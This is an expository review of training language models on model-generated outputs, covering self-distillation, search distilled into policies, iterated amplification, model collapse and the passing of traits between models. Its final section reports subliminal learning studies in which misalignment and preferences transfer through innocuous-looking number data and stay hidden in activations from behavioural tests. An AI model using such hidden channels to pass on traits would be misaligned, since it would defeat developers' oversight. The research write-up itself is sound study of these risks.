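Without outside checking, repeating this training reinforces whichever answers the model already favoured, so average accuracy rises only if the model favours the right answer on most questions. If accuracy starts at 60% on 70% of the questions and at 40% on the rest, the average rises from 54% towards a limit of 70%. If the questions are split evenly between the two kinds, the average stays at 50%.

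The PaLM result was better than this example predicts. A vote over many samples already gives the model's most common answer to most questions, so sharpening alone would have left the vote's accuracy near 74.4%. The rise to 82.1% means the student's most common answer changed on some questions, probably because reasoning it learned on other questions carried over. But Ding and Zhang did observe the danger in the example. When they rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, it solved fewer problems than before when given 32 attempts at each.

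*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) proves that the majority is reliable when the training data are correct demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning and the models can represent the correct rule exactly. A developer trains several models on random resamples of the demonstrations and has them vote on every token. Most of the models tend to be right at each step, even if different ones are wrong at different steps. For reasoning of 10,000 tokens and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, 21 models are enough. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, whereas it can grow for a single model trained to fit the demonstrations.

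The developer can then distil the vote into one student by training it on reasoning that the 21 models write for new prompts. With 1,000 demonstrations, about 16,000 such prompts are enough for the student's error to shrink at the same rate as the vote's. The student's error is guaranteed only to be at most five times the vote's plus a further term, so the student may not match the vote. Its main advantage is that the developer runs one model instead of 21.

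### Training a model to make many attempts

A developer who plans to keep sampling many answers may want a different kind of student. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, adjust a model's training to the procedure that will later use its answers. If a program will make N attempts and a verifier will pick out a right one, they multiply the usual training signal for each question by

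N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

where p is the chance that one attempt is right. With N = 64, a question that the model solves 1% of the time keeps 72% of its usual weight. A question it solves half the time gets almost none, because 64 attempts are nearly certain to solve it already.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 67.6% of competition mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 59.8%. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. A version of the training designed for voting raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 23.9% to 26.2%, but the standard errors were about 2 points, so that gain could be due to chance.

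Distilling the results of many attempts makes the student's answers less varied. This helps when the student answers once, but limits what the next round of sampling can find. In the same study, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 35.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 40.0% for a model trained to be sampled 16 times.

Votes and best-of-N also discard any useful reasoning in the losing attempts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, try to recover it by distilling attempts into a model while it is answering a question. They train a small set of weights added to the model on eight attempts from several models, and the model then writes a new solution from the question alone. In one test, they chose only attempts with wrong answers, so a vote would score zero. Qwen3-4B still solved 69.5% of the problems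 on AIME 2025.

The model may not have learned the answers from the failed attempts, since Qwen3-4B scored 71.7% on the same test with a longer thinking budget and no attempts to learn from. The added weights had also been trained earlier, in one version on solutions by much stronger models. That training doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that trained on the same solutions but read the eight attempts in its prompt scored only 16.7%. When some of the eight attempts were right, the method beat extended thinking by an average of 10 points across ten tests.

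### Search distilled into a policy

The clearest success has been in board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration and applied it to Hex. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations and find better moves. The network then trains on the moves the search chose. In the next round, the search starts from better suggestions, so it finds even better moves.

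*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, starting from random play. For each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded how often the search visited each possible move. The network learned to predict those frequencies and the winner of the game. After 40 days of training, the full program, network and search together, had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

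Playing without search, the final network was rated 3,055, roughly level with the version that beat a European champion in 2015. Distillation had therefore made a strong player of a network that started with no playing strength. With search, the same network was rated 2,130 points higher. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

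Unlike a majority vote, search in Go also relies on rules that determine exactly which position follows each move and who won. A network that favours a bad move will lose games because of it, so the training data can correct the preference.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar cycle for questions that have no score or winner. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, describes its two steps. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, the model trains to give the combined answer directly. The person then starts again with copies of the improved model. Christiano wanted to train models on tasks too complex for a person to judge, without relying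 on a reward that a model could learn to exploit. The tests used simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person.

This cycle can achieve more than repeated voting because splitting a question can produce answers that no single copy would have given. Suppose a model can work out where a card ends up after one shuffle. Two copies can handle two shuffles if the second starts from the first's answer. A student trained on the pair's answers can then handle two shuffles on its own, and two copies of that student can handle four. If every round of training works perfectly, a single student can handle 1,024 shuffles after ten rounds.

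Several writers see this kind of cycle as a way to keep improving language models. In a 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong, Gwern Branwen argued that much of the value of a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 is the training data it produces for its successor, because a developer can cut the dead ends from a successful solution. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe search and learning as a continuous cycle in which search finds good answers and learning makes the next search more effective. Sessa and colleagues say that BOND follows the principles of iterated amplification, with sampling and scoring as the amplification step.

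Distillation can also make the next amplification step faster. In *Thinking Slow, Fast*, Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025) distilled small Llama models into students with a faster architecture. Generating 512 answers took one student 11.6 seconds and its teacher 58.8. The students solved fewer mathematics problems than their teachers with the same number of attempts, but they solved more under most time limits because they could make more attempts.

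### What doesn't compress

Some computations are too long for one pass through a network. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, applies its layers one after another to produce each token. A transformer with 60 layers can apply 60 layers in sequence before its first token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can apply 600,000 in sequence, because each token can depend on the ones before it. Altabaa and colleagues cite proofs that writing out steps gives transformers sequential computation they otherwise lack, in proportion to the number of steps.

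The card example avoids this limit only because shuffles have a shortcut. A student can combine a shuffle with itself to get the effect of two shuffles, combine that with itself to get four, and reach 1,024 in ten steps. If a process has no shortcut and each of its 1,024 steps depends on the last, training cannot make a 60-layer network compute the result in one pass for every input, though the network could memorise particular results.

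Experiments fit this distinction fairly well. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber fine-tuned models on worked solutions while gradually removing the steps. GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. The multiplication requires 81 single-digit products, but none depends on another, so a network can compute many at once.

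*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that some longer procedures can be distilled into direct answers much more successfully than others. The Meta researchers trained Llama-2-70B-chat on the final answers it had reached through these procedures, keeping only answers that were consistent across samples. On a task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, the original model scored 30.0% when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. The student scored 98.0% answering directly, probably because the consistency check had removed most of the wrong answers from its training data. Distillation also worked for procedures for ignoring irrelevant opinions in a prompt and for judging other models' answers. It failed for step-by-step reasoning on grade-school mathematics, where the student did about as badly as a model that had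 always answered directly.

The training method may partly explain that failure. Deng and colleagues removed the steps gradually and got a 7-billion-parameter model above 50% on the same mathematics test without written steps. But models still do much better on hard mathematics when they can reason at length. Even Ding and Zhang's gains with thinking mode off came with longer answers, so at least part of the reasoning had moved into the answer.

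A search result may also contain no pattern to learn. A program that tries all 10,000 codes on a lock will open it, and a student can memorise that code, but the code won't help the student open the next lock. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, and a student trained on the successful results of a search may still need to search.

Imperfect transfer also limits repeated cycles. In the card example, suppose each student gets 1% of questions wrong even when its teachers' combined answer is right, and no later step corrects the errors. Each round doubles the number of earlier answers that have to be right, so accuracy falls to 73% after five rounds, 28% after seven and nearly zero after ten. Checking the answers in each round could prevent this, but that again requires a verifier.

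Even with good transfer, each round of amplification may add less than the one before. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tested best-of-N sampling on mathematics with a weaker and a stronger model. The weaker model kept improving as N grew, because more attempts gave it more chances to find a right answer, while the stronger model soon stopped improving. A developer would need harder problems, a better scorer or a different kind of search to keep the cycle going.

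## Loss of accuracy and diversity along a chain of models

Small losses can add up along a chain of models. A student may lose 1% of its teacher's range, its own student another 1%, and so on down the chain. Model collapse is the loss of quality and diversity that can occur when models train repeatedly on model outputs. Its severity depends mostly on what other data is added to the training data along the way.

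### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest chain is made of normal distributions (bell curves) rather than neural networks. The first curve has a variance of 1. Each later curve is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the curve before it, using maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. Only the second curve is fitted to the original 100 numbers.

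The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. On average it comes out slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n numbers, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation, or 0.99 here. After 50 generations, it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60% of the original.

The median chain does worse than this average, keeping only about 37% of the original variance, because a few chains stay wide by luck and pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance would keep the average at 100%, but the median would still fall to about 60%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that even with this correction the variance of every chain eventually shrinks to zero. The time this takes grows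 roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that what happens to a single chain matters more than the average over many, since nobody can afford to train a large language model many times.

The centre of the curve also drifts as the curve narrows. Each refit moves the centre at random by about a tenth of the current standard deviation. After 50 generations, it is typically about 0.63 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

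Words can vanish in a similar way. Suresh and colleagues also study a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word is missing from one generation's sample, its probability becomes zero and it never returns. Their bound, which closely matches simulations, gives a word that occurs once in the original text about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with about 82% for a word that occurs ten times and nearly 100% for one that occurs 100 times. Real language models give some probability to words missing from their latest training data, so they should lose words more slowly.

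### Where the losses come from

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error, which it credits to earlier work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. A finite sample leaves out rare cases, the student may be too small to represent its teacher's distribution, and training may not find the best fit. A larger sample directly reduces only the first of these errors.

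Errors of the second and third kinds may also be in the same direction in every generation. If each generation adds a random error of size 0.01, the total after 100 generations is typically about 0.1, because the errors partly cancel. If each adds 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 1.

Selection is a fourth source of loss, and it can act much faster than sampling. Suppose a teacher uses one phrasing 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each student learns perfectly from outputs its predecessor sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The first student uses the more common phrasing 62% of the time, and the tenth uses it 98% of the time. Selection can also improve a chain if a verifier, rather than the model's own preference, determines which outputs to keep.

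### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous with *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and a 2024 article in *Nature*. They described an early stage of collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which it blends distinct kinds of data and its output hardly resembles the original data.

For their language test, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on a standard set of real text, then fine-tuned each successor on text generated by its predecessor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the outcome was milder than its reputation suggests. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. The later models mostly generated text to which the first model would have assigned a higher probability than to real text, but they also generated some that it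 would never have produced.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, an unlimited rise in error, a loss of all variety and a loss of rare cases only. In one image-generation experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it reported a collapse because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse can be avoided, because the error had stopped rising. *Context Collapse* (2026) still counts at least eight definitions in use.

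### Replacing or accumulating data

In most of the early experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. The next model started from random weights and trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

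When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger dataset doesn't explain the difference.

The earlier regression example, y = θx + noise, shows why. The first model's estimate of θ has a random error e₁ with variance v. The model then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise. If these labels replace the old ones, the second model's estimate is θ + e₁ + e₂. The nth model's error is the sum of n independent errors, so its expected squared error is n × v.

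Now suppose the datasets accumulate, and write tₙ for the nth model's estimate. The n − 1 older datasets together give the previous estimate, tₙ₋₁, and the newest dataset alone would give tₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The datasets are equally large, so the new estimate is a weighted average:

tₙ = [(n − 1) × tₙ₋₁ + (tₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = tₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Each new error counts for less than the one before, and the expected squared error is

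v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the third column, each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, but the dataset grows as fast as it would by accumulation.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate | Same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
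| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error has risen by less than two thirds. The same amount of entirely real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its initial value.

Accumulation worked less well for image models trained on photographs of faces. Their error still rose, though much more slowly than when new images replaced old ones. The later models kept major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

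### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows, when a fixed share of that dataset is synthetic. For linear regression with many more examples than features, they find

error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where d is the number of features, n the number of examples, σ² the noise in the labels and p the synthetic share. The gap between the synthetic data and the truth is c². More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c². The table sets σ² and c² to 1.

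| Examples per feature | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

This supports the paper's best-known claim, that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. It also shows that 1% hardly matters until the dataset is very large. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem. With enough real data, the best weight for them approaches zero.

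Dohmatob and colleagues found the same levelling off in small networks trained on handwritten digits. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, adding synthetic text slowed the improvement. They expect the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this. Larger models did better than smaller ones when trained on less than about 10 billion tokens of purely synthetic text, and worse when trained on more than about 30 billion. Neither they nor Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested language models on human writing, because larger language models had written the "real" stories in both studies.

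The two results are compatible. Keeping the original data prevents error from growing without limit along a chain, but more data stops helping if the gap between synthetic and real data stays fixed and the synthetic share doesn't shrink. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression chain has such a fixed gap, so its error never improves, although it stays bounded.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely for models pretrained on web data, because developers add to their data instead of replacing it. They still expect some loss of rare cases but don't know how much. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation study, so this isn't an independent assessment of that study, but their assumptions about data are easy to defend.

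They also find that when models copy observed frequencies, as the word-counting model above does, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. For datasets as large as the public web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare knowledge can disappear much sooner. In Suresh and colleagues' bound, a word's survival depends on how often it occurred, so a word that occurs once is soon lost even from an enormous dataset. The proofs for accumulation don't rule out such losses, because they limit the average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear.

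*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to networks of models that learn from each other. Whether a model collapses depends on whether errors from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models. A student can therefore go through one generation of distillation without collapsing, even if it trains entirely on synthetic data, as long as its teacher has learned only from stable sources.

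Another remedy is to check outputs and remove the bad examples. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, this makes c² smaller, which lowers the level at which improvement stops. The best test of this on a chain of language models comes from a study of how language changes as it passes from one learner to the next.

### Ten generations under three filters

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran chains of ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model generated 50,000 passages at a temperature of 0.8, and the next model was trained on them. Every generation started from the same base model, so losses could pass down the chain only through the text.

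One chain kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated best. LLaMA-2-13B rated passages on whether they could answer questions, were consistent and kept their meaning when summarised. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B. COGS tests whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar words and structures, and systematicity measures how far sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

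| | Start | Generation 3, no filter | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on COGS | 34% | 39% | 21% | 41% |
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Without a filter, the chain improved for about three generations and then declined. A developer who stopped after three generations might have concluded that the method was safe, but the text was already becoming more uniform. Uncommon irregular verbs had become regular by the third generation ("wringed" for "wrung"), while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic sentence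 patterns after about nine.

With random filtering, systematicity ended at 0.33, close to the unfiltered result, so the quality filter's benefit came from which text it kept, not from training on less text.

The quality filter preserved accuracy better than variety. Verb forms still became more regular, and systematicity ended above the 0.43 that Guo and colleagues measured in human writing, so the text had not simply stayed human-like. They measured the text after filtering, so some of the apparent benefit may come directly from discarding bad passages. The COGS scores avoid this problem because they test the model itself. However, the judge was a larger model, with knowledge that the 7-billion-parameter models may have lacked. A judge from a different model family gave similar results.

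### When one cycle goes wrong

Shorter chains can improve a model considerably. In *CycleDistill*, Halder, Jayakumar and Dabre (2025) had language models translate 20,000 sentences from an Indian language into English and trained them on their own translations, for three rounds. They scored the results with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short runs of characters. The table shows three of their chains without soft labels. The first two had no example translations in the prompt, and the third had four.

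| Model and language | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Bengali | 41.4 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Malayalam | 22.8 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi, four examples | 24.1 | 18.9 | 51.1 | 21.0 |

The first two chains made most of their gains in the first cycle, while the third chain got worse in the first cycle and improved in the second. The Gemma chain stayed level after its first cycle, but both Llama chains fell sharply in the third cycle. As in the earlier studies of reasoning traces, some of the improvement may reflect a better output format rather than better translation.

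Halder and colleagues report that faulty or misaligned translations in any one cycle could lower scores by up to 30 to 40 chrF points, and that later cycles compounded the damage, though fine-tuning on accurate translations could repair it. The bell curve's steady 1% loss is therefore a poor guide to short practical chains, where a single bad dataset can do more harm than many generations of sampling error. The method also needs a competent starting model. None of the models they tried could produce usable translations from Manipuri, and repeated cycles did not help.

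### Rewriting without training

Text can also deteriorate when models repeatedly rewrite it, even without any training. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined for dropping a load of slabs ended as a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

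On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost facts four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, though these rates are uncertain. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the loss.

Repeated rewriting can increase variety in wording even as the original facts are lost. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked models to rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, they usually fell into a loop, such as alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

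These results provide little evidence about model collapse, because the model's weights never change, so errors made while rewriting one document don't carry over to others. In a training chain, an error in the data can affect everything the student later writes. But a student can also average over many examples, which gives it some protection against errors that a rewriting chain lacks, because each rewrite depends on a single previous version.

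### What developers do

Commercial model development differs from the experiments with the worst results. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta pretrained successive Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, and that leading developers already hold large collections of text written before model output became common. They know of no frontier developer that initialises a new model with its predecessor's weights. Some developers, including phi-4's, also check synthetic data by running code or comparing answers.

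Fine-tuning more closely matches the replacement experiments. DeepSeek's six small students, for instance, learned to reason entirely from data that R1 generated. But that chain was only one generation long, and the students started from separately pretrained base models.

Starting from a new base model may not be enough to prevent decline. Guo and colleagues went back to an undamaged base model in every generation, and their unfiltered chains still declined because all the new training text came from the previous model. Fresh human data would help, as would a verifier where one exists. Neither is guaranteed to preserve rare knowledge, since new data may not include it and a quality filter won't necessarily select for it.

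## Transmission of traits and biases from model to model

A student can pick up its teacher's preferences, opinions and dispositions as well as its skills. Along a chain, a trait can persist, decay or amplify from one generation to the next. If a teacher names the owl as its favourite animal 40% of the time, its student might do so about 40% of the time (persistence), 20% (decay) or 60% (amplification). Amplification is the most worrying, because a tendency too weak to notice in one model could become strong a few generations later.

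### Traits hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. They used fine-tuning or a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) to give a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed answers that were badly formatted or contained words. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues report that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

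The student started from the same model as the teacher, without the trait. A control student trained on numbers from a model with no preference. When the researchers asked both students for their favourite animal, the teacher's student tended to name the teacher's favourite more often than the control did. The researchers found the same effect when the training data was code or reasoning traces, and when the trait was misalignment.

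*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the animal experiment and extended it to people. In the most striking case, about 78% of a Qwen2.5-7B student's answers named Trump, compared with 0.06% of the control's. But students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

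The trait would have been hard to detect by inspecting the numbers. A simple classifier given one sequence from a teacher with the trait and one from a control ranked them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A student can still learn from such a faint signal if it sees enough examples, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of the effect usually rely on tens of thousands. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that animal preferences could also pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, strongly for two of five animals, weakly for two and not at all for one.

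### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only if the student shared its teacher's base model or had a closely matched one. A toy model with two weights, a and b, suggests why. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on a + b and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Strengthening the teacher's preference by raising b by 1 also raises its number output by 1. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match that output will raise a and b by 0.5 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's increase in preference from numbers alone. If the student were a different model whose numbers depended on a − b, matching the same output would raise a and lower b, which would weaken its preference for owls.

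Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own training loss. The main idea fits in one line. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights and J the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to the weights. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, and imitation moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

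Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. It can be zero, however. If the numbers didn't depend on b at all, the student would learn nothing about owls. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but no minimum size, and it covers a single small step, while fine-tuning takes many.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in one direction. Telling a model to love cats works much like adding such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Undoing that shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. Preferences that the vector couldn't produce, such as those for giraffes and frogs, didn't transfer through numbers either. A vector also predicted numbers from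 its own model better than numbers from another model, which is consistent with the need for teacher and student to share a base model.

That need may apply only to numbers. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) in which traits passed between models with different architectures through ordinary language.

### The LoRA critique

Most experiments on open models fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

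W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α here is just a scaling constant. The number r is the adapter's rank. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has only 64,000. A low rank therefore forces the student to find a simple change that fits the data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank and found that transmission rose and then fell as rank increased. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned wolves after training on the outputs of a teacher with a preference for wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

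| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and no rank worked for dolphins. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can either memorise which digits the teacher tends to write or adopt the preference that goes with them, and that some ranks favour adopting the preference.

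The trait also depended heavily on the system prompt. Here are the wolf results at rank 32:

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

When the prompts didn't match, the rate depended almost entirely on the test prompt, so the student was probably just giving the model's usual answers under that prompt.

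Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three open models, but they interpret this differently. Full fine-tuning could still install a steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently, so they see low rank as part of the mechanism and not as a flaw in the experiments. They also point out that Cloud and colleagues saw the effect in small networks after a single step of plain gradient descent, so it doesn't require LoRA in principle.

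The effect is real but fragile. Several groups have reproduced it on open models, using LoRA and usually matching prompts, and commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA. The strongest original results are harder to judge because Cloud and colleagues got them by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its method. Those results fit the critique if the service used LoRA, but if it updated every weight, the effect can persist under full fine-tuning in some large models. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that the service they would need to repeat the experiment is no longer available, so outsiders can't easily find out which method it used.

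### A hidden trait over ten generations

Vo and colleagues extended the number experiment to a chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers and had it generate the next set, and so on for ten generations. Only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. After the large first drop, each generation's rate was on average about 10% lower than the previous generation's. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

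The trait persisted more strongly in the models' activations than in their answers. Vo and colleagues measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. In one of the later layers, the tenth generation still had about 58% of its teacher's shift. With an empty system prompt, these students never mentioned owls. But when the researchers added a student's average shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers with the same prompt. A developer who tested only behaviour with that prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

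The chains weren't typical, however. Among eight teachers with equally strong preferences for owls, the share of output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers had high pass rates. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left little to train on and the trait disappeared.

### Traits in plain sight

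A teacher's ordinary text usually shows its traits openly, which should make them easier to pass on. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, misanthropy and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They fine-tuned a model to show a trait, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on its output, and repeated the cycle. Another model scored the trait's strength on a scale up to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first fine-tuned model.

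In chat training, traits mostly persisted or decayed. With enough data, bliss stayed level for 20 cycles. Superstitious optimism increased when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle when the first model had trained on 26. None of ten repeats of the run with the increase, using the same first model but new random seeds, reproduced it.

They also trained models on free-form documents, as a small stand-in for pretraining. Amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). When a trait did grow, the text usually got worse, and in one of these trials the model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. These experiments used small datasets, so they are weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

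Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best. Traits reliably amplified over a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the latest weights, but mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the initial model. In the one exception, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

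Restarting from the original weights each round can keep a trait from compounding. Suppose a round of preference training triples the odds that an answer shows a trait. A model that starts at 10% and keeps its weights goes to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in four rounds. A model that restarts at 10% and gets the same push each time stays at 25%. Continual DPO also did less damage to the text, so a developer could more easily miss the change, although sentences became much shorter.

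### Biases the model already has

Earlier work had made amplification look more likely. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues (not the *Dr. OPD* team), in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained repeatedly on its own political articles. They also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that biases in a model's prior, meaning what it favours before it sees any data, must amplify under repeated training.

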